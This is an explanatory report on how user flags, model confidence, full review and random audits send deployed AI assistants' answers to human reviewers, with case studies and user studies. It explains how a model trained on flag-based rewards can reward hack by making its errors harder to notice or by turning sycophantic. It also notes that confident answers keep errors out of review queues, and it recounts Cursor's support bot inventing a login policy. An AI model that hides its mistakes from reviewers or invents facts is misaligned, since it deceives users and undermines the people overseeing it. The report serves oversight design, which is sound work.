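# User-Triggered Escalation as an Oversight Signal for Deployed AI Assistants

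## What user-triggered escalation is

User-triggered escalation means sending an AI assistant's answer to a human reviewer because the user flagged it as unsatisfactory. A user can flag an answer with a button, a thumbs-down, a typed or spoken request, or a report form. Operators, the organisations that run assistants, depend on these flags because an assistant gives far more answers than people could read.

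*Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole loop with an exchange from an online data science course at the University of Michigan. A student had to find the three airlines with the most flights and the lowest percentage of delays. The student's code kept returning the wrong airlines, so they asked the course's AI tool how to rank by both measures at once. The tool's hint was to make separate ranking columns and then sort by one and by the other. The student rated the hint unhelpful and added a note for the instructors saying that the ranking columns already existed and they didn't know what to do with them. An instructor replied that a sort accepts a list of columns with a matching list of directions, and linked to an example. The tool emails students when a reply is ready. The instructor also belonged to the team that offered the tool, so the people running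 it saw what the hint had left out.

That hint was accurate but left out the step the student was stuck on, and somebody has to judge whether the gap was bad enough to matter. In this report, a *failure* is an answer that a competent reviewer with the relevant facts would judge wrong, harmful or seriously incomplete. A *false flag* is a flag on an answer that was not a failure, such as one that was true but unwelcome.

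Flags and escalations are also separate events, and their numbers can differ a lot. During the four-week course, which had 82 students, the tool produced 673 hints. Students rated 146 of them unhelpful but escalated only 16 to an instructor, and all 16 escalations came from nine students. A hint took about 20 seconds, while an instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average, and Phung and colleagues think this difference reduced the number of escalations. They graded only seven of the 16 replies as high quality, so an escalation does not guarantee a correction.

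### The forms a flag takes

In the big consumer assistants, the usual flag is a thumbs-down or its equivalent under each answer. In Gemini, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a signed-in user clicks "Bad response" and may then pick a reason, write a comment and attach uploaded files. Google receives the conversation whether or not the user adds any of these, including personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. Google states that specially trained teams review feedback, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. A separate "Report a problem" form takes general complaints and an optional screenshot.

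ChatGPT users can tap a thumbs-down and then select an issue, such as "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form for reporting content, but says only that its Model Quality team "may" review what people report. According to OpenAI's account of its data handling, a limited number of authorised employees and contractors may read user content when they need to, for purposes such as investigating abuse or improving the models. OpenAI does not promise that a person will read any given thumbs-down. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that after a thumbs-down, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training.

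Anthropic's Claude works in much the same way. When a user on a consumer plan gives a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and its *Is my data used for model training?* lists analysis, research and training among the uses. Employees cannot open a user's conversations by default, and Anthropic names two exceptions, which are consent given as part of feedback and enforcement of its usage policy. The flag therefore allows employees to read the conversation but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. On Claude's business plans, the customer's administrators can switch off the thumbs-down button for the whole organisation, which stops members from sending Anthropic flags that way.

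Such buttons are widespread partly because app stores require them. Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The rule concerns offensive content, so an app can comply without giving users an obvious way to report a wrong answer about a tax deadline.

Customer-service assistants tend to ask users directly whether they got an answer. Microsoft's *Work with system topics* describes the defaults in Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own assistants. When a conversation ends, the assistant asks "Did that answer your question?" Clicking "No" leads to a step named Escalate, as does typing "Talk to a human". If the business has connected a contact centre, an employee sees an alert, reads the conversation history and takes over, according to Microsoft's guide to handing over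 conversations. Assistants built directly in Copilot Studio lack that connection by default, and until someone adds it, a user who asks for a person gets a short automatic message.

The same Escalate step also receives conversations that nobody flagged. When the assistant cannot match a question to anything it covers, it asks the user to rephrase, twice by default, and then escalates on its own. This is *model-triggered escalation*, in which the system sends a question or answer to a human because it is unsure or has no answer. It misses mistakes the system makes confidently, which a user can still flag. Microsoft's analytics label conversations from either route "escalated sessions" once they reach the transfer, so an operator who wants to count user flags has to record separately what triggered each escalation.

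Users also complain in the conversation itself, far more often than they press a feedback button. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, and in about 2% of conversations. An automatic classifier found negative wording in about 7% of turns. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the classifier's negative verdicts 85% of the time. These were professional programmers using an internal tool, so the percentages may not carry over to the public, but the gap is more than tenfold, so the comparison should still hold even if the percentages are well off. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in long chats, feedback of some kind makes up more than half of what users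 type at later turns.

Typed complaints are plentiful partly because many of them are not about failures. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, which is a new request and not a sign that the recipe was bad. They had a model judge whether negative feedback from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgments. An operator who treats every typed complaint as a flag will collect many more flags than a button would, but perhaps half of them will concern one user's taste or circumstances.

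### Repair, evidence and training data

Operators can use a flag to repair one answer, as evidence about the system, and as training data. The channel has to be designed differently for each use, and operators who build it for one often make another harder.

Repair means that the person who flagged an answer gets a better one. It has to be quick, and the system needs a way to send the reply to that person. The Michigan tool and a working Copilot Studio handoff both provide one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer a corrected answer from a person in response to a thumbs-down. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account and Anthropic removes the user's ID before using feedback, which protects privacy but would also make it difficult to reply. Privacy and replies are compatible, though, since the Michigan tool hid students' identities from the instructors and still delivered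 each reply to the right student.

A typed complaint can lead to a repair without a reviewer, because the assistant reads the complaint and tries again. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what the complaint contributes by having models revise answers from real conversations with and without it. A larger model resolved the user's issue 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. A smaller model went from 26% to 53%. Another model scored the revisions, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. It agreed well with humans on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, and there the complaint raised the larger model's rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So the complaint seems to give the model information it lacks. But the user has done the reviewer's work, and the operator learns of the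 failure only if someone goes through the logs.

A flag used as evidence counts towards a conclusion about the assistant as a whole. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that one bad experience need not mean that anything is wrong with the system, but many similar reports may. Its proposal borrows from systems such as the one that collects reports of vaccine side effects: people report specific experiences, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. In one of its examples, a hospital pools clinicians' reports about an AI note-taker and finds that it tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, which no single report would establish. The administrator may be the developer, an organisation that uses the product (the hospital here) or an outside body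 such as a regulator. Flags used this way can wait days for an answer, but they are much less reliable as evidence if only some kinds of user report.

The third and most automatic use is as training data. The developer stores the conversation with its thumbs-down and uses the pair to change how a later model answers. Nobody has to read the conversation. A thumbs-down is a flag as soon as the user taps it, but it becomes an escalation only when it sends the answer to a person.

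### From failure to flag

A failure leads to a flag only if the user notices that the answer is bad and then takes the trouble to report it.

Even an angry user can fail to notice that an AI's answer is false. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, were logged out when they switched devices. "Sam" in customer support told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reported that "Sam" was an AI bot and the policy did not exist. According to eWeek, users believed the policy was real, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions, until the company's co-founder wrote on Reddit that there was no such rule.

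Four quantities describe the chain:

- *f*, the failure rate: the share of all answers that are failures
- *n*, the chance that the user notices a failure
- *s*, the chance that a user who has noticed a failure flags it
- *g*, the chance that a user flags a good answer

The probability that an answer draws a flag is then

P(flag) = f·n·s + (1 − f)·g

The first term covers flagged failures and the second covers false flags. Because *s* applies only to users who have already noticed the failure, we can multiply the three factors without assuming that noticing and reporting are independent. The product n·s is the *reporting rate*, the share of failures that users flag. The formula leaves out one case, the user who flags a failure for an unrelated reason. For example, a Cursor customer might have given the invented policy a thumbs-down because they thought it was a bad policy.

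In an invented example, f = 0.05, n = 0.4, s = 0.05 and g = 0.0005. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are failures. Users notice 20 of those and flag one, so the reporting rate is 2%. The other 950 answers are good and receive 0.475 flags in total. The operator therefore sees about 1.5 flags per 1,000 answers, roughly a third of them false. Of the 49 unflagged failures, 30 went unnoticed and 19 were noticed but not reported. The total flag rate of about 0.15% does not seem unreasonable compared with the 0.6% of turns on which Google's developers used thumbs up or thumbs down.

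False flags make up such a large share even though *g* is tiny because good answers outnumber failures nineteen to one. Nam and colleagues warn that a correct answer can annoy someone who doesn't follow it, while a subtly wrong one can satisfy its reader.

If the developer halves the failure rate to 0.025 and nothing else changes, flags fall from 1.48 to 0.99 per 1,000 answers. If the failure rate stays at 0.05 but the mistakes become more plausible, so that users notice 20% of them instead of 40%, flags fall to 0.98. The two changes look almost the same on the operator's dashboard, although users receive half as many bad answers after the first, and after the second they receive just as many as before and notice fewer of them. The operator cannot distinguish these cases from the flag count, however large it is, and needs another source of information about *f* or *n*.

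### How training on a reward works

The difficulty gets worse once developers use flags in training. A *reward* is the score that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, describes the usual training process. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and tune it on examples of ideal responses. Then they repeatedly give it prompts, rate its responses, and adjust it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. No user has seen these new responses, so past thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot score them directly. A common solution is a *reward model*, a second model that learns from past reactions to predict how users would rate a new answer.

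Developers usually combine several reward signals, and the weights can determine which answer training favors. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that someone asks whether a business plan is sound. A blunt, accurate answer gets 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for how much users like it, and a flattering answer gets 0.4 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and user approval the rest, the blunt answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.50. If correctness carries only 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.75 and the blunt one 0.44, so training makes flattery more likely.

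If the reward is simply minus one point for every flag, the average reward per answer is −P(flag), and a model can raise it through any factor in the formula. The developer wants the model to lower *f*. But making mistakes harder to spot, which lowers *n*, also raises the reward. In the example above, halving *n* raises it very slightly more than halving *f* does. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model can also lower *g* by no longer telling users true things they dislike, which is a form of *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. None of this requires the model to intend anything, because the update rule reinforces whatever scored well, and a score based only on flags does not distinguish a corrected mistake from a hidden one.

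## Choosing which answers reach a human reviewer

Someone has to read the answers to tell a corrected mistake from a hidden one, and reading is slow. The four basic rules for choosing what people read are to review everything, review answers with low model confidence, review answers that users flag, or review a random sample. The last is a *random audit*, in which people review answers drawn by chance with a known probability, whether or not anyone flagged them.

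### One week under each rule

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a week, and 400 of them are failures. Each review takes two minutes, and the reviewer is always right. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Rule | Answers reviewed | Hours | Failures found | Found per hour | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 333 | 400 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Review what the model is unsure of | 1,000 | 33 | 150 | 4.5 | 62.5% |
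| Review what users flag | 100 | 3.3 | 40 | 12 | 90% |
| Review a random sample | 200 | 6.7 | 8 | 1.2 | 98% |

Reviewing everything finds every failure but takes more than eight people working full time. Flags give the best return on an hour of work, because 40% of flagged answers are failures, compared with 4% of all answers. But there are only 100 flags. After three hours and twenty minutes the reviewer has read them all, and hiring a second reviewer would not produce any more. The other 360 failures never enter the queue. (The reporting rate here is 10%, which is generous next to the 2% in the earlier example.)

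The random sample finds failures no faster than reading everything does, but it is useful for estimating the failure rate. Eight failures in 200 answers suggests a rate of 4%, which is correct, while the flag queue would suggest 40% and the model's queue 15%. The estimate is rough, because a sample of this size would contain between 3 and 13 failures in about 19 weeks out of 20. Nothing the model writes affects an answer's chance of being sampled, whereas it can keep answers out of the other two partial queues by sounding surer or by making mistakes that are harder to spot.

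The rules differ in timing too. A user can flag an answer only after reading it, so the flag cannot stop the user from acting on a mistake straight away. When the model has low confidence in an answer, an operator can hold it back until a person has checked it.

### Reviewing everything at an eye hospital

CataractBot is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about cataract surgery at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. The hospital aimed to have an expert check every substantive answer. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment…* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) analyses 24 weeks of its use, during which 318 patients and attendants (the people looking after a patient) sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors checked the answers to medical questions, and two patient coordinators checked the answers to logistical ones, such as when to arrive.

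The bot replies in about nine seconds, using a knowledge base that the hospital curates, and marks its answer as unverified. It then sends the question and answer to the patient's doctor and asks whether the answer is accurate and complete. If the doctor clicks "Yes", the bot tells the patient that the answer is verified. If the doctor clicks "No", the bot tells the patient to wait, the doctor types a correction, and the bot works it into a new answer. After three hours without a verdict, the bot also sends the question to a second doctor. After six hours it reminds both doctors, and three times a day it sends them a list of everything overdue. Coordinators work under the same rules.

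Verification took 160 minutes on average. Most of that was probably waiting, because experts who clicked "No" supplied a correction about a minute and a half later. Although the hospital meant to review every answer, patients could read the unverified answers in the meantime, including answers to questions like whether they could drink tea before surgery.

A senior surgeon chose which corrections to add to the knowledge base, so that the bot could use them the next time someone asked. The experts marked 65.6% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. There was no comparison group, and the experts who supplied the corrections also graded the answers, so some of the rise could come from easier questions or more lenient grading. Still, about three quarters of the corrections added information that the bot had lacked, and "I don't know" answers became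 rarer over the study, as one would expect if the additions were working.

The seven experts had 1,797 answers to check, only about eleven a day between them, but they left 25% of the logistical answers unverified, compared with 1.3% of the medical ones. Most of the neglected questions came on the day before surgery, when patients repeatedly asked about the schedule. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest the experts had little incentive to deal with these questions, because the answer to "When is my surgery?" applies to one patient and cannot go into the knowledge base, so supplying it did not reduce their future work.

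The experts also disagreed with each other. One doctor approved an answer that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the knowledge base. The bot then varied between the two answers and "10-14 days", and individual doctors kept correcting it. The failure rate measured by full review therefore depends on which doctors review the answers.

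Experts reviewed nearly all of CataractBot's answers, so their rejections show roughly what a narrower rule would have missed. They rejected about 319 answers, 145 of which were "I don't know" replies. If CataractBot had sent experts only "I don't know" replies, as the health chatbot ASHABot did, they would have had about 240 answers to read instead of 1,797. But they would not have seen the 174 substantive answers that they rejected.

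### Full review as a first stage

An operator can also review every answer for an initial period only. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the system may handle that category alone, and Fortune (2026) reports that 10% are reviewed after that. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 after the renewal, and that an automatic rule refers complex cases to clinicians throughout.

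The early results show that a full review can find disagreements that a model trigger alone would miss. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, escalated the other 28% to a physician itself. Doctors also checked the recommended renewals and agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In about 6.5% of all cases, then, the system recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. Under the model trigger alone, no doctor would have looked at those cases, and nobody could have calculated their share from the escalated ones. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong.

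The later 10% will work as a random audit only if the pilot draws it by chance, rather than having someone pick the cases that look interesting.

### When a review is worth its cost

A model trigger needs a cut-off, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct. Letting the answer stand costs nothing if it is right and the full price of an error if it is wrong, so the expected cost is

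(1 − p) × cost of an error

Escalating costs one review, whatever the answer turns out to be. The system should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a review

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If an error costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%. Any other threshold costs more on average, because the system would either escalate answers that aren't worth reviewing or fail to escalate some that are.

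We can use the same inequality to compare the queues from the invented week. A flagged answer has a 40% chance of being a failure, so reading it is worthwhile if the harm from a failure outweighs 2.5 reviews, or five minutes of a reviewer's time. An answer from the model's queue has a 15% chance, which raises the threshold to about 13 minutes. For an answer picked at random, the threshold is 50 minutes. An operator who reviews everything is implicitly assuming that the average failure does at least that much harm, which is plausible for prescriptions but much less so for pasta recipes.

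The derivation assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they correct only half, a review prevents half as much damage, and when an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. Some kinds of error are also easier to fix than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a score for ranking answers when reviewers can read only a fixed number. The score multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how fixable the error is and how much harm it does, then divides by the cost of the review.

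One test of the score used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking by the chance of error alone and ranking by the full score both filled the review queue almost entirely with wrong answers. The available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors selected by the full score, compared with about 43 of those selected by the chance of error alone.

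However, the full score left unreviewed every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because such errors have no single obvious correction. The errors that remained were also more serious on average. An operator who wants to repair as many answers as possible might accept this, but one who uses reviews as evidence about the system would miss a whole class of failure. The errors were synthetic, and Park and colleagues set the values for fixability and harm by hand.

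Operators can also reduce the work in each review by asking people about only part of an item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, had language models rate scientific papers on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and added human judgments on only three. They could then predict a paper's average review score almost as well as with human judgments on all ten. They used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, so the result is probably optimistic.

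### When models escalate in practice

The threshold is useful only if the system has a decent estimate of *p* and acts on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions, including whether a hotel guest cancelled, a lender approved a loan or readers found a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. To measure a model's caution separately from its self-knowledge, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases. They then calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which is its threshold in practice.

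The thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even at 100% confidence. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%, but in the Qwen3.5 family the smaller model had the lower threshold, at 56% compared with 81%. Replacing one model with another from the same developer may therefore sharply raise or lower the number of escalations, even if the quality of the answers stays the same.

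The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the hint, they behaved as if they were right between 76% and 97% of the time, but their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. Such bias shifts the point at which a model escalates. If a model overestimates its chance of being right by ten points and its escalation threshold is 75%, it will escalate only when its actual chance is below 65%.

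Models made better decisions when they were told the costs and could reason before choosing. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B initially made the lower-cost choice 62% of the time. Stating the costs raised this to 64%, reasoning alone left it at 62%, and the two together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, also helped. After training on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the costs, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision that was not in its training.

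That near-perfect score depends on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure, usually too high, and then did the arithmetic correctly with that figure. When errors were penalized four times as heavily as escalation, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model how to use an estimate of its own reliability but had not given it one, and deployed assistants rarely receive such a hint with each question.

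A second model can supply the estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used decisions already labelled by people to train a simple statistical model that predicts when a language model will make a mistake in content moderation (deciding whether a post or video breaks a rule). The predictor used the probabilities the language model gave to the possible verdicts, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear rule. On English text judged by GPT-4o-mini, the predictor escalated 148 of about 900 decisions, while the best single measure of uncertainty escalated 331. The predictor was also better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

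Bachar and colleagues put the cost saving in that case at 71%, which is probably too high because their formula counts each caught error twice, once as an avoided loss and again as a deduction. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the predictor saved nothing for some of the models. It also has to be trained on labelled mistakes. If an operator takes these only from flagged answers, the predictor will find the mistakes that users notice, a bias that labels from a random audit avoid.

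### Why confident errors pass a model trigger

Every model trigger relies on some sign of doubt, which may be a phrase such as "I'm not sure", a stated confidence, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or different answers when the same question is repeated. A model that has learned something false may show none of these signs, because it will give the same wrong answer fluently each time. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes wrong knowledge, which usually leaves no detectable uncertainty, from missing knowledge, weak reasoning and randomness in the output, which often do.

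In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two small open models, reworded each question many times, and sorted the wrong answers into three groups: those where some rewording produced the right answer, those where the model admitted doubt, and those where the model stayed confidently wrong however the question was worded. When the instructions never invited the model to say "I don't know", the persistent confident errors made up 36% of all wrong answers. Adding that invitation turned most of these errors into admissions of doubt and cut their share to 4%.

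So a line in the instructions can make many errors detectable by a model trigger. The errors that persisted despite that line were the hardest to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 50% of them on average, compared with 31% of the answers in which the model admitted doubt, though the detectors varied widely. Most of the remaining errors, 64% of all wrong answers, were ones that some rewording would have corrected, and the detectors missed 36% of those.

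Newer and larger models can still be badly overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol judged whether 9,852 texts contained a given kind of error and rated its confidence in each verdict. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, which included 69% of its mistakes. An operator who escalated everything below 0.9 would have sent about 12% of the verdicts to human reviewers and caught about 31% of the mistakes, compared with about 12% if the same number of verdicts had been chosen at random. The model was judging other systems' texts, and its confidence in its own answers could follow a different pattern.

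On plain factual recall, the best current models are much better at declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and the lowest rate is 4%. If a model with that rate answered a hypothetical 70% of questions correctly, it would answer about 1.2% wrongly and decline or partly answer the rest. A trigger that escalates when the model declines would work well for such questions. It would work less well for a long answer that leaves out one important step, like the hint in the Michigan data science course, because the model may assign high confidence to everything it did write.

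### When it helps to combine flags with model doubt

Users can flag a confident error if its effects are visible, as when code crashes. They are likely to miss errors that look right, such as a plausible but wrong dose or a deadline that is off by a week, but the model may well have low confidence in those answers. User flags and low model confidence complement each other most as triggers for review when users can check the answers that the model gets confidently wrong.

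Logs from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that models and users stop work for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests or ask for missing access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much. The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. These stops also went to the user rather than a separate reviewer, so they show what triggers each kind of stop but not how many failures a review team would find.

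The benefit of reading both the model's queue and the user flags depends on how much they overlap. In the invented week, the model's queue contains 150 failures and the flags contain 40. If every flagged failure is already in the model's queue, reviewers who read both find 150 failures. If there is no overlap, they find 190. If the two are unrelated, about 15 failures appear in both, so reviewers find about 175. In that case, the flags add about 80 reviews and 25 failures to the model's queue, which is more than nine failures an hour and well worth the time. But even with no overlap, 210 of the 400 failures are in neither.

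The two triggers are probably related, because the model's tone affects the user. Hedging prompts users to check an answer, so they are more likely to question answers in which the model has low confidence. Kim and colleagues point out that a wrong answer stated with confidence gives users no such cue. Cursor's support bot, for example, presented an invented login policy as fact, and customers believed it. With errors like this, the model's confidence keeps the answer out of its queue and also makes users less likely to flag it.

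Only full review or a random audit is designed to reach answers that neither the model nor a user flagged. If the two triggers are unrelated, about 8,920 answers in the hypothetical week would be in neither queue, and 225 of them would be failures. Reading a random 200 of these 8,920 answers would take under seven hours and turn up about five failures.

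## Which failures users report and which they miss

Whether a user notices a failure (*n* in the formula for flags) and then reports it (*s*) depends largely on what the user can see, so the failures that both triggers miss are not a random sample of all failures. The table sorts failures by what the user can see.

| Class of failure | Example | What the user needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
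| Visible at once | The assistant misunderstands the request, uses the wrong format or refuses | Only the answer |
| Visible with expertise | A plausible but wrong drug dose | Knowledge of the subject, and a reason to apply it |
| Visible later | A filing deadline that is off by a week | The consequences, which may come long after the chat |
| Hidden | The assistant says it sent an email but didn't | Evidence from outside the conversation |
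| Welcome | The assistant agrees that a coincidence proves a plot | Willingness to doubt an answer they like |

Whether and when a user notices a failure depends on the user as well as the answer. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose immediately, while a patient may find out only by feeling ill. A user can also learn later of a failure they first missed, as when someone calls to ask about an email they should have received.

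Flags can be very misleading because users report some classes of failure more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant produces 1,000 failures: 200 visible at once, 400 visible with expertise, 200 visible later, 100 hidden and 100 welcome. Users flag 5% of the failures visible at once, 0.5% of those that take expertise or time to see, and none of the hidden or welcome ones. The operator receives ten flags about failures visible at once and three about everything else. If the developer then fixes every failure that is visible at once, flags drop by 77% but failures by only 20%.

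### Failures that users see at once

In an early study of ChatGPT, most of the reasons users gave for being dissatisfied concerned surface problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, paid 107 people to review a month of their own conversations and pick out answers that had dissatisfied them. After discarding unreliable entries, the researchers had 377 answers from 94 people, all written by GPT-3.5. Participants could give several reasons for each answer. Of all the reasons, 32% were that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted, 20% concerned format or tone, and 5% concerned refusals. Together, these three categories made up 58%, and a reader can see all of these problems without knowing the subject. Another 21% were that the answer was too general or unoriginal.

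Only 16% of the reasons concerned inaccuracy, although participants rated it the most serious problem on average, at 6.5 out of 10. Participants could only report errors they recognised, so the 16% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was wrong. Inaccuracy made up 17% of the reasons from people who said they knew a lot about language models and 12% from people who said they knew little. The first group may have caught more errors or asked questions that produced more of them.

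About a third of the time, participants did not try again in the conversation to get a better answer. They had noticed the problem and could still describe it weeks later, but an operator searching the logs for typed complaints would have found none.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied this kind of silence on a much larger scale, in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user gave any sign of it, such as a complaint or a correction. The model found failures in 63% of the conversations. It classed 12% of these failures as visible, 9% as mixed and 79% as invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

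The 79% probably overstates how much users let pass. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. Most commonly, the conversation ended abruptly without explanation, and a transcript cannot show whether the user noticed the failure and gave up, noticed nothing, or had what they needed. The overall failure rate also depends on how the model classifies failures. A second model agreed with its labels 94% of the time, but the two models could both be stricter than a competent human reviewer.

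Even so, half is a lot for such a generous test. It counted any sign of trouble in the text, whereas an operator who relies on a button hears only from users who press it.

Potts and Sudhof gave four newer models 2,000 of the old opening messages, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures are still invisible. But no users saw these new answers, so this part of the study cannot show which failures users today would let pass.

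The subject of the conversation also matters. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where, as Potts and Sudhof point out, users can check the result and tend to push back. In creative writing, a more typical failure was an answer that served a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that neither the user nor the assistant remarked on it. An operator who compares flag rates between subjects may therefore conclude that the assistant is worst at programming, when programmers are just better at noticing its mistakes.

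### When people with expertise miss the error

Users who know a subject can still miss a chatbot's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food assistance and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

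On average, the suggestions raised accuracy from 49% to 70%, but wrong suggestions led people away from answers they would have got right. For 35 of the questions, at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion. The control group answered 38% of these correctly, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, where the control group scored at least 75%, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

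The result on easy questions matters most for flags. Most caseworkers knew enough to reject the wrong suggestions, yet many accepted them, and someone who accepts a wrong answer has no reason to flag it. Users therefore miss some failures that they could have caught if they had answered the question themselves first.

The caseworkers also judged the chatbot's overall accuracy poorly. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with its actual accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. With a flag button, they would probably have flagged some correct answers too.

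The setting may have made errors harder to catch than they are at work. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and participants spent less than 40 seconds on the typical question. A caseworker with a policy manual and a real client might be more careful or more rushed.

Programmers can test an answer by running it, but they miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and submitted the other 43 uncorrected. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or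 5 out of 5.

Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

A recent visible failure may also make people check more carefully, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, users of an assistant that rarely fails visibly get fewer reminders to check, and the reporting rate for subtle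 errors could fall as the obvious ones disappear.

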